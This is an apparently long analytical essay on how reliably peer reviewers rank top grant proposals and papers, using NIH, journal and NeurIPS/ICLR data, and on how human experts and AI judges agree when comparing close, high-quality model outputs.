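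Erosheva and colleagues object to using local reliability even for decisions at the top. NIH tells its reviewers to place each application among all possible applications, and they may focus on spotting the weak ones. The same reviewers might make finer distinctions if asked to compare only the best. That is a reasonable defence of the reviewers, but the result for an applicant near the cut-off still depends on the scores they actually gave. Reviewers also don't seem to switch to comparing only the best when a panel meets to discuss the stronger applications. Erosheva and colleagues cite evidence that they tend to stick to their first scores and that other panel members follow those scores closely.

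A funder could avoid some of this confusion by reporting the error variance, or the chance that a proposal of a given quality succeeds. Removing weak applications from the data doesn't automatically change either number. In the example, a proposal whose true quality is 3 points above a fixed funding line would still score below it about a quarter of the time with three reviewers.

### The cost of a wrong order

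A funder may not need to worry much about mistakes between proposals of nearly equal quality. The three-reviewer panel in the example gets about a third of its choices wrong, but the proposals it funds are on average 7.2 points better than the pool, which is 82% of the 8.9-point gain from a perfect selection.

The top pick is less reliable. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains why the highest item on one measure is usually not the highest on another, even when the two are strongly related. Plotted on a graph, the items form an oval with a rounded end, so those furthest along one axis tend to fall a little short of the maximum on the other. Suppose a pool contains 100 proposals with an average quality of 50. The best would have an expected quality of 65.9, while the one with the highest average score from three reviewers would have an expected quality of 62.9. Choosing by score therefore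 loses about 3 points, which is small given that a single reviewer's score is typically off by nearly 8.

All of this assumes that values follow a bell curve. Many outcomes have a heavy tail, where a few items are worth far more than the rest, and citation counts are strongly skewed this way. The standard simple model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. In the version used here, a share p of items have values above 25 ÷ √p, and the average is 50, the same as for the bell curve.

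| Position in the pool | Quality under the bell curve | Quality under the Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 55.3 | 55.9 |
| Top 10% | 58.1 | 79.1 |
| Top 2% | 63.0 | 177 |
| Top 1% | 64.7 | 250 |
| Top 0.1% | 69.5 | 791 |

Under the bell curve, moving from the top 20% to the top 10% adds 5% to quality, while moving from the top 2% to the top 1% adds only 3%. Under the Pareto, both moves add 41%, and the relative differences don't shrink further up the ranking. These percentages assume that zero on the scale means worthless.

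Suppose a three-reviewer panel must choose between the best and second-best of 100 proposals. Under the bell curve, the two are on average 2.3 points apart. The panel picks the wrong one about 36% of the time and loses 3.5% of the best proposal's value when it does. Under the Pareto distribution, the best is typically worth 1.41 times the second-best. If reviewers' errors grow in proportion to quality, and one reviewer's reliability on a logarithmic scale is again 0.40, the panel is wrong only about 24% of the time. But each mistake loses 29% of the best proposal's value, so the average loss is several times larger.

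The assumption about errors matters a great deal. If a typical reviewer missed by 8 points however good the proposal was, nobody would confuse a proposal worth 250 with one worth 177. Similarly, when Bartoš and Martinková simulated quality with a moderately long upper tail, panels that selected only a small share of applicants usually found more of the true best than the bell-curve formula predicted. Serious mistakes are common only if exceptional work is also exceptionally hard to judge, or if the scale hides the difference. For example, a reviewer whose highest possible score is 6 cannot report that one proposal is worth ten times another.

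The fall in agreement also depends on quality following a bell curve. If quality follows a Pareto distribution instead, the best fifth of the pool has the same distribution as the whole pool, only scaled up. If errors are also proportional to quality, R on the logarithmic scale is still 0.40 in that fifth, and reviewers should agree about the best items as well as they do about the whole pool. But the NeurIPS 2021 committees shared even fewer highlighted papers than a bell curve would predict. Either the quality of those papers had no Pareto tail or the reviewers couldn't see it. The second possibility is more worrying, because the conference would then be making serious mistakes that didn't show in its scores.

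### When the whole pool improves

A pool can become harder to rank because its weaker work improves. Suppose the weaker applicants in the example catch up, raising average quality from 50 to 60 and reducing the variance from 40 to 10. With the same reviewers, R drops from 0.40 to 0.14, and the reliability of a three-reviewer average drops from 0.67 to 0.33. A panel that funds a fifth of the proposals would now fund work with an average quality of 62.6, up from 57.2, but a second panel would disagree with far more of its choices. Reliability drops because of the narrower spread, since raising every proposal by 10 points would leave it unchanged.

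The spread of ICLR paper ratings narrowed in a similar way, and AI help with writing could also narrow the spread in proposal quality. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026) compared human-written and AI-written proposals for eight research projects. The AI proposal's advantage over the human one fell as the human proposal's score rose (correlation about −0.95), which suggests that the AI proposals varied much less in quality. Eight projects are weak evidence, and the result doesn't establish that AI raises average quality. The human panel preferred the human proposal in five of the eight cases, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI proposal in all eight.

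In *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, an essay based on almost four decades in research funding, Müller (2026) expects AI to make proposals more alike and polished writing less informative. How this would affect rankings depends on whether polish used to indicate quality. If it only misled reviewers, making every proposal equally polished would make the ranking more accurate. If well-prepared projects tended to produce well-written proposals, reviewers would lose a real clue to quality. They might still agree with one another if they all turned to some other surface feature, such as the applicant's reputation.

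## Whether high scores predict later success

Reviewers can agree with each other and still choose badly, so researchers have also compared scores with what the winners went on to produce. The largest data set covers grants from NIH. NIH gives each application that its committees discuss a percentile score, which is the percentage of the committee's applications that were rated at least as well, so a lower score is better.

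### Two readings of the same NIH grants

An analysis of 137,215 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 found that grants with better scores tended to produce more papers and citations. It counted papers that acknowledged the grant and appeared within five years, and citations of those papers up to 2013. A score about 10 points worse (one standard deviation) was associated with 14.6% fewer papers and 18.6% fewer citations.

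Reviewers could predict success without reading a single proposal, by favouring applicants who already publish a lot. The analysis therefore compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publication record, degrees, career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity. Even then, a score 10 points worse was associated with 7.3% fewer papers, 14.8% fewer citations and about 14% fewer patents. Reviewers apparently saw something in the proposals that a CV would not have shown, although no adjustment captures everything that makes a scientist well known.

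Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the data and reached a much less favourable conclusion about the scores. Many of the grants would have no chance of funding today with the scores they received, so the reanalysis included only the 102,740 with a score of 20 or better. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variance in citations. Of the grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% had no citations.

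They also calculated the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1, and a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5. NIH's percentile scores had an AUC of 0.54.

Fang and colleagues add that if NIH could fund only half of these grants and chose them by score, a grant from the more-cited half would have a 58% chance of funding. That is hard to reconcile with their AUC, which implies a chance of about 54% at most, assuming a better score never makes high citations less likely. With either figure, scores predict the outcome of any single grant poorly.

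The two analyses conflict much less than their conclusions do. In Fang and colleagues' data, each percentile point of improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations on average. The scores they kept had a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, so a score one standard deviation better went with about 54 more citations, or 18% of the average of 291 for grants in the full data set. But individual grants varied around the average by about 600 citations, so scores explained less than 1% of the variance in citations (54²/600²).

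The share of variance indicates how well a score predicts the outcome of one grant, but an agency that funds thousands of grants cares more about the average outcome. If NIH had funded the better-scoring half of these grants instead of a random half, the slope implies that the funded grants would have averaged about 47 more citations each, or 16% of the average. The AUC can't show this because it depends only on whether a grant had more than about 128 citations, so a grant with 130 counts the same as one with 5,000.

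Some of the link between scores and citations might not reflect good judgment. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. Funding also became more competitive, so recent grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. This may have affected their own figures, but it doesn't explain the link in the full data set. When the analysis of that data set was limited to comparing grants from the same committee and year, a score 10 points worse went with 19.6% fewer citations, a slightly larger drop than without that limit.

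### The very best scores

Fang and colleagues, though otherwise pessimistic, found that grants with a score of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than grants with worse scores. Among grants scoring from 3 to 20, they found no significant difference between those with neighbouring scores, and concluded that reviewers could not tell which of those applications would be more productive.

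That comparison was too weak to support the conclusion. With about 5,000 grants at each score and a standard deviation of 600 citations, the difference between neighbouring groups has a standard error of about 12 citations, larger than the 9.6-citation difference the comparison would have needed to detect. Comparing scores of 3 to 7 with scores of 16 to 20 would have been a better test. The overall slope doesn't settle the question either, because the grants at the very top contribute to it.

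In the full data set, too, the relationship was steepest among the best scores. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants with scores near 10. Such papers are so rare that this difference doubles the average number per grant. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that reviewers cannot tell excellent proposals apart. It makes more sense when percentiles are converted into distances on a bell curve, where the 1st and 3rd percentiles from the top are 0.45 standard deviations apart but the 10th and 12th are only 0.11 apart. Two percentile points therefore represent a much larger difference in quality at the extreme top than near a typical funding line. Reviewers may be able to recognize an exceptional proposal but have little idea whether the 10th-percentile proposal is better than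 the 12th.

### Smaller grant studies

Results from individual NIH institutes are mixed. Fang and colleagues cite two analyses that found no correlation between percentile scores and productivity, one of more than 400 renewal grants at the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) and the other of 1,492 grants at the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI).

But NIGMS had earlier found a weak link between scores and output. *Productivity Metrics and Peer Review Scores, Continued* (2011) and the post it followed covered 789 grants from 2006, nearly all with scores below 20. Grants with better scores had more citations, by a margin 3.5 standard deviations above what a random ordering would produce. Citation counts varied widely, with the middle half of grants receiving between 26 and 156. The trend was clearer for renewals than for new projects, which makes the later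 null result for renewals surprising. For new projects, output fell slightly until about the 12th percentile and then rose again.

Sample size may explain part of the conflict. If the true correlation were 0.09, as in Fang and colleagues' data, a study of 400 grants would detect it only about 40% of the time. A study of 1,492 would detect it more than 90% of the time, so sample size is less likely to explain the NHLBI result. However, a later NHLBI analysis of 6,873 grants, *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, did find a modest association. It counted papers that had more citations than 90% of papers on the same topic from the same year.

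Jeremy Berg ran NIGMS when it published the 2011 analysis. In *Scientific approaches to science policy* (2013), he wrote that the analysis showed no noticeable drop in productivity even near the 20th percentile, so an institute that stopped funding at the 10th was leaving a lot of productive science unfunded. This point is about the general quality of proposals near the funding cutoff, and it would hold even if the scores ranked them perfectly.

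The most favourable result comes from outside NIH. Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014), in *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, studied 227 biomedical projects that a funder had chosen from 2,063 applications after reviews run by AIBS. They report that scores explained 44% of the variance in citations, but they calculated this after averaging the citations of projects with the same score, which removes most of the differences between individual projects. Their comparison of individual projects with scores above and below the median implies a figure of about 3%.

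Gallo and colleagues excluded one project with an excellent score and an unusually high citation count to avoid creating a false trend. This is a normal statistical precaution, but 30% of the projects received 89% of the citations, so the excluded project was the kind that a funder hopes its reviewers will find.

### Accepted papers at machine-learning conferences

Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often that year's submissions had been cited. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. For the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but did badly at picking out good ones.

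Range restriction explains part of that contrast. If scores follow a bell curve and are equally informative throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers implies about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is two standard errors lower, which is only suggestive. The rejected papers also ended up in venues of very different prestige, while the accepted ones all had the NeurIPS label, and a better venue may itself have brought more citations.

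Later studies with larger samples found a weak positive link between scores and later success among accepted papers too. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) examined thousands of ICLR and NeurIPS papers with at least one citation. *ReviewGuard* (2026) examined the 1,000 most-cited of 5,567 accepted papers.

| Work compared | Number | Correlation of score with citations | Source |
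|---|---|---|---|
| NIH grants, score of 20 or better | 102,740 | 0.09 | Fang and colleagues |
| AIBS-reviewed projects | 226 | about 0.18 | Gallo and colleagues |
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected | 680 | 0.22 | Cortes and Lawrence |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 7,801 | 0.09 to 0.10 | *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* |
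| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.15 | *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* |
| Most-cited accepted papers | 1,000 | 0.18 | *ReviewGuard* |

These studies count citations differently, and the AIBS figure is converted from the comparison of high and low scores. Still, the results for selected work are all small and positive. The 2014 figure for accepted papers is low, but with only 414 papers it is compatible with the later NeurIPS results, so "no correlation" was probably too strong a summary.

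The 2014 reviews contained more information about future citations than the main score did. Reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper might have a major impact, and their answers correlated with citations at 0.16 among accepted papers. Their confidence in their own reviews had the strongest correlation, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and later attract more citations.

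### Famous papers that journals rejected

Accepted and rejected papers can be compared in a way that grant proposals can't, because rejected papers are usually published elsewhere. Researchers followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. The three journals published 62 of them, and other journals published 757. Manuscripts with more favourable reviews generally earned more citations, but the three journals had rejected all of the 14 most-cited papers.

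The journals rejected nearly everything, so they could have missed the most-cited papers by chance. If they had picked 62 of the 819 published manuscripts at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about a third of the time. Editors rejected 12 of the 15 most-cited papers (80%) without sending them to reviewers, close to the 77% rate for all manuscripts. So there is little sign that these journals were especially likely to reject papers that later became highly cited. They seem to have been no better than chance at recognizing them, although with so few papers a moderate ability could have gone unnoticed. Some of the rejections may also have been sensible, since a clinical journal can turn down excellent laboratory research because its readers are doctors.

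Something similar happened at NeurIPS in 2014, where the most-cited rejected paper gathered more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (Paine and Fox, 2018) reports more reassuring results for ecology. Paine and Fox asked researchers where they had previously submitted the manuscripts of 10,580 published papers. Only 3.8% of rejected papers were later cited more than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. Papers that became among the most cited in their journal had been rejected before review at 23% of the rate for ordinary papers, and after review at 41% of that rate.

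Some of this success may be an effect of the rejection. Authors tend to cite prestigious journals more, and 78% of rejected manuscripts moved to a journal with a lower impact factor. A paper that lost the advantage of a famous journal could fall below the median without being any worse. Paine and Fox acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by comparing rejected papers with others in the journal that finally published them. When authors resubmitted to a journal of similar standing, their papers received 16% fewer citations than papers that had been submitted there first. That difference is harder to attribute to prestige, and it suggests that the editors who rejected the papers had noticed real weaknesses in them.

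### From weak prediction to poor judgment

These correlations show that reviewers are bad at judging excellent work only if citations measure merit, the funded or accepted items are a fair test, nothing after the review changes the outcome, and a better judge could have foreseen more.

In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) object to using citations as a measure of merit, because scientists cite papers largely to support an argument. Striking positive results therefore attract more citations than equally careful studies that found no effect, and some papers with more than a thousand citations report effects that nobody can reproduce. Both authors worked for the NIH centre that runs most of the agency's reviews, so they had a stake in the question, but their objection is a good one.

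Citations are also very unequal. In the *ReviewGuard* data, the top 100 papers had 56% of the citations that went to the top 1,000. A few highly cited papers can dominate a correlation based on raw counts, but a logarithmic scale treats the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 citations as the same size as the difference between 10 and 20.

Results for other outcomes are mixed. The NIH scores predicted patents about as well as they predicted citations. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found no relationship between ICLR review scores and a measure of how disruptive a paper later proved. Accepted and rejected papers also had nearly identical averages on that measure, which range restriction can't explain. But the measure is an imperfect standard of merit, because disruptive papers are those that redirect later research, and a paper can be sound and useful without doing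 that. The papers also date from 2017 to 2025, so the newest had had little time to influence later work.

Nobody knows what the rejected grant applications would have produced. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined, and 97% of those funded had scores of 30 or better. This narrow range of scores, known as range restriction, lowers any correlation between scores and citations among the funded applications.

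NIH scores predict citations only weakly even after correcting for this. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.09 in the best-scoring fifth corresponds to about 0.19 over the whole pool, which still leaves more than 96% of the variance in citations unexplained.

About 15% of the awards in Lindner and Nakamura's data went to applications that would have lost on scores alone but that NIH staff considered promising. Staff also negotiated with applicants to fix weaknesses that reviewers had found, while the scores stayed the same. Both practices make scores look less predictive than they are. Among the 1% of grants in the full NIH data set with scores worse than 50, those with worse scores even tended to receive more citations.

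Other changes could instead make the scores look more predictive than they are. NIH cut the budgets and durations of worse-scoring projects more heavily, and these projects waited longer for their money, which could reduce their output. The effect may be small, since Gallo and colleagues found no link between a project's budget and its citations. Lindner and Nakamura argue that a proper test would fund projects at random across the entire range of scores. This would address the missing proposals and selection by staff, but not the flaws of citations as a measure.

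Even an ideal reviewer would predict poorly when an experiment fails for reasons that no reader of the proposal could have known, or when a rival publishes first. But reviewers don't yet predict as well as they could. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that authors' rankings of their own submissions predicted citations better than review scores did. The papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations, on average, as those they ranked lowest. Authors know their work better than any reviewer does, but they may also promote their favourites more, which would make their rankings partly self-fulfilling.

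Suppose that an NIH panel's average score has a reliability of 0.61, that its reviewers share no bias, and that citations follow merit perfectly. By a rough calculation, scores and citations would then correlate at about 0.50 among the best-scoring fifth. That figure already accounts for reviewer noise and range restriction, so something else must explain why the observed correlation is only 0.09. Merit may be only loosely related to citations, and a correlation of about 0.24 between them across the whole pool would be enough to explain the gap. Or reviewers may share biases that make them worse judges than their agreement suggests.

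Citation data can't separate these possibilities because they measure only the combined strength of two links, one from scores to merit and one from merit to citations. They therefore don't show that the panel's judgment is poor. But the panel's scores barely predict which of two good proposals will be cited more, which is a problem when it has to choose between proposals near its funding line. The panel would need other evidence to show that its scores track merit any better. Even a weak signal can be useful to an agency that makes thousands of awards.

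## Human and AI judgments of excellent model outputs

Most of the evidence that reviewers struggle to rank the best work comes from grants and papers. Applying it to feedback on language models takes an argument with three premises:

1. The model outputs that judges compare are close in quality, like proposals near a funding line.
2. Judges of model outputs are about as uncertain as peer reviewers.
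3. Developers use the resulting scores much as funders and conferences do.

If all three premises hold, rankings of excellent model outputs should be about as unreliable as rankings of excellent papers. But each premise holds only in some settings.

### Where the analogy holds

How close the outputs are in quality depends on why someone is comparing them. A company testing rival models will often see a good answer next to a poor one. In best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the candidates are usually one model's answers to the same prompt, so they tend to be much more alike.

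Two answers to the same prompt are easier to compare than a cancer proposal and an epidemiology proposal because they respond to the same instructions. A grant reviewer also has to forecast whether the project will work, whereas someone judging a translation can read the finished product. If the output is code or a proof, the judge can sometimes run it or check it. But the value of a research plan or a business strategy depends on later events, so the judge has to forecast much as a grant reviewer does.

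Best-of-n picks one winner, as a panel does, but training averages out much of the random error in individual judgments. Judgments can also be very cheap. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report that an AI judge can give 19,500 verdicts on pairs of answers in under an hour for less than $7. They estimate that the same work would take people 100 days of non-stop reading and cost about $82,000.

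### Experts judging professional work

Expert judgment is slow even when experts only have to compare two finished pieces of work. The tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), an OpenAI benchmark covering 44 occupations, take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled work by AI models and a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour, and two experts agreed 71% of the time.

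That percentage can be converted into a reliability. If scores follow a bell curve and there are no ties, two judges who see the same random pair will prefer the same item with probability

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(R) ÷ π

where R is the reliability of a single judge and the arcsine is in radians. A judge who knew the latent quality exactly would still disagree with a human judge some of the time, because the human makes errors. The formula for that case has √R in place of R.

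| R, one judge | Two such judges agree | A perfect judge agrees with one of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 54% | 62% |
| 0.34 | 61% | 70% |
| 0.40 | 63% | 72% |
| 0.61 | 71% | 79% |

By this conversion, the experts had a reliability of about 0.61, well above the 0.40 in the grant example and the 0.27 or less estimated for first-round ratings at ICLR. The conversion is rough because the experts could call a tie. Still, it suggests that professionals comparing finished work on one task are more reliable than people reviewing papers, so the second premise looks too pessimistic here.

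However, the benchmark covers the whole range of quality, and some comparisons were easy. For example, outputs from Gemini and Grok models often lacked the file they were supposed to include. Nobody has tested the same experts on only the best fifth of the work, but if their errors stayed the same size, their reliability would be about 0.26 and they would agree about 58% of the time.

Some of the disagreement may also reflect different priorities. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better at following instructions and getting calculations right. An expert who cares most about presentation and one who checks the arithmetic could reasonably choose different winners.

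Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. They describe this as only 5% below the agreement between experts. Chance agreement is 50%, so the grader was 16 points above chance, compared with 21 for the experts. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, and if the grader's errors are independent of the experts', its scores would correlate with latent quality at about 0.62, compared with 0.78 for one expert. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend expert comparison over the automated grader.

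### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, studied research ideas, whose value can't be seen from the text alone. In an earlier experiment, experts had scored ideas about language models, some written by researchers and others generated by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts preferred the AI ideas.

The new study recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Each chose a topic and received an idea at random, without learning whether a person or the AI had produced it. Nineteen got human ideas and 24 got AI ideas. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the data set, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers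 and code.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ones. Afterwards, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. This put the human ideas ahead on every measure, but with only 43 projects, none of those differences was statistically significant. Counting every review separately gives the human ideas a significant advantage on most measures, but it treats several reviews of the same project as independent. The safer conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead, and it's unclear whether they fell behind.

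Poor execution probably isn't the main explanation. Researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas (an average of 94, compared with 113 for the human ideas), but reviewers rated both sets of projects almost equally on code quality and on how faithfully they followed the original idea.

If the later scores are closer to the truth, the first reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones by about 1.3 points overall. That error was systematic, because all of them read the whole idea without knowing how the experiments would turn out.

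Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases, and for the AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. This is weaker evidence because, with 24 ideas, a correlation could easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, and noise in both sets of scores pulls it toward zero.

This study shows that readers comparing outputs side by side can favour the wrong group when an output's value depends on what happens later. Like the GDPval comparisons, it covers the whole range of quality. Nobody selected the best ideas, and the average scores were middling, so it doesn't show how well experts would rank ten excellent ones. A newer model might also produce ideas that hold up better.

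### Answers from a single model

Feng and colleagues come closest to testing whether evaluators can reliably rank the best outputs. They collected two sets of six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard set, one capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all six, as in best-of-n. A separate reward model gave the answers in the hard set more similar scores than those in the easy set.

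AI judges then compared every pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. They could choose either answer or call a tie. The two verdicts on a pair count as inconsistent if they favor different answers or if only one is a tie.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, six different models | Inconsistent pairs, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
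| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 AI judges tested, yet it contradicted itself on a quarter of the close pairs. A smaller judge did almost as badly when a different model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the answers, so the effect doesn't seem to come from one model's style.

The table does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro is more reliable than people, because its two figures measure different things. The AI figure compares verdicts from the same judge. The human figure, which comes from 20 graduate-level annotators and 50 questions, compares verdicts from different people on the two orders, so it includes differences in taste as well as inconsistency. Even so, two people reached the same verdict on about two-thirds of the close pairs, taking 10.4 minutes per comparison instead of 7.3.

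These results support the first premise for best-of-n and for training on samples from one model. However, they test whether the answers are close in quality more directly than whether they are excellent. Nobody removed weak answers, so six equally mediocre answers could have produced the same result.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports reviewer agreement separately for better and worse work, although it studied papers rather than model outputs. It used 984 submissions to a review system for language technology conferences. The correlation between human reviewers' scores was 0.21 for accepted papers and 0.41 for rejected ones. This fits the pattern of weaker agreement on better work, but only 26 rejected papers had more than one review, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

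Six AI reviewers showed the opposite pattern. Each one's scores, with the prompt that worked best for it, correlated more strongly with human scores on accepted papers (0.25 to 0.37) than on rejected ones (0.11 to 0.27). Hatzel and colleagues compared each AI score with the closest human score for that paper, and accepted papers had an average of two human reviews, while rejected papers had 1.1. The AI reviewers therefore had more chances of a match on accepted papers, so the stronger correlation doesn't mean that they are better at judging good papers. With the same prompts, their scores missed the average human score by between 0.65 and 1.21 points on a five-point scale, while guessing 2.5 for every paper would have missed by 0.68.

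### Correct answers and preferred answers

An AI judge's performance depends heavily on whether one of the answers is correct. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models released as recently as March 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. One of their benchmarks, JudgeBench, labels answers for objective correctness. Another, MT-Bench, records which of two chatbot answers a human expert preferred.

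| Judge | Matches the correct answer (JudgeBench) | Matches the human preference (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 84.9% |

Newer judges are much better at finding the correct answer but barely better at predicting human preferences. One likely reason is that people's preferences are inconsistent, so even an excellent judge couldn't match them much more often. The second premise therefore fails for many questions with checkable answers, where the best judges are now very accurate, but it looks more plausible when the choice is a matter of preference.

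Norman and colleagues argue that even the MT-Bench percentages flatter the judges because some agreement happens by chance. They recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51. For each judge, the gap between percent agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points, which Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

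Chance agreement can't explain the whole gap between percentage agreement and kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, which would give a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement were 50%, or 0.77 if it were one-third, as Norman and colleagues suggest. They report 0.51. Ties probably explain the rest, because the percentages exclude pairs that the human called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, a third benchmark, every pair has a winner, and the same model's 95.6% agreement implies a kappa of 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

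If that explanation is right, the judges often picked a winner when people saw no difference. Those pairs matter most when comparing excellent answers, and some may have no correct order. Norman and colleagues cite work by Guerdan and others on "rating indeterminacy", where more than one verdict is reasonable. A judge that disagrees with a person about such a pair isn't necessarily wrong, but a training procedure that requires a winner will still record one.

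None of the three benchmarks is limited to excellent answers, so these results also describe judgments across the whole range of quality. Norman and colleagues turned off or restricted step-by-step reasoning in several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models might judge better without those limits.

### Order effects and ties

A judge can give the same answer every time because it keeps making the same mistake. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored highest, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it favored one position, choosing it about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would choose it half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a smaller bias, choosing one position about 62% of the time.

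Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias. A developer can correct for position bias by showing each pair to the judge in both orders, but then has to decide what to do when the verdict changes. The preference for longer answers was tiny in all 21 judges, at least with the single prompt that Norman and colleagues used.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, asked four small open models which of two passages better answered a search query, using pairs that human assessors had graded differently. The models changed their verdict in 24% to 45% of comparisons when the passages switched order, and the paper treated these reversals as ties. Reversals were most common when the models compared the best passages with merely acceptable ones, the comparison closest to the top of the range. But even when the models compared one of the best passages with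 an irrelevant one, the verdict changed in nearly a third of cases.

When the models gave the same verdict both times, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. Most of their failures were therefore reversals, which a developer can detect by asking twice. The models' confidence was much less useful, because in about three-quarters of the reversals the model was more than 95% confident in both contradictory verdicts.

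These rates are probably too high for the best current judges on ordinary comparisons. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed their judgments on only 2% to 4% of pairs on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The task also matters. Qwen 3 8B reversed its judgments on 19% of pairs on MT-Bench, 37% on JudgeBench, and 42% to 45% of the passage comparisons. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on a quarter of close pairs, so a strong judge can have the same problem when the answers are similar enough.

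### Lenient scores

AI judges also tend to be generous. The four models in the passage study gave a higher grade than the human assessors in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%. This is a problem when a judge gives nearly everything a similar, fairly good score, because the scores then barely distinguish good work from excellent work. Adding one point to every score wouldn't change the ranking.

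Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found this pattern in a much larger study. They had language models generate hypotheses from the puzzles behind scientists' recent papers, then asked those scientists to rate the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. They obtained 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 people. Three AI judges rated the hypotheses with the same instructions, and no judge's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any measure.

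The scientists scored weak hypotheses harshly, while the AI judges rated almost every hypothesis in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Encouraging the AI judges to use extreme scores barely helped. They did better when asked to compare two hypotheses, matching the scientists' preferences 53% to 61% of the time. However, their choices changed when the researchers rephrased the question without altering its meaning.

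Two AI judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the scientists' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The judges may be biased toward AI writing, but the scientists didn't score their own hypotheses, so we can't confirm from the survey that the judges were wrong. In the study of research ideas, the human experts also rated AI ideas as more novel before anyone had tried them.

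The scientists' ratings are also an imperfect standard. They knew that an AI had written the hypotheses, and they rated those that resembled their own ideas as more feasible and more likely to be true. Personal taste probably accounts for some of what the AI judges failed to predict.

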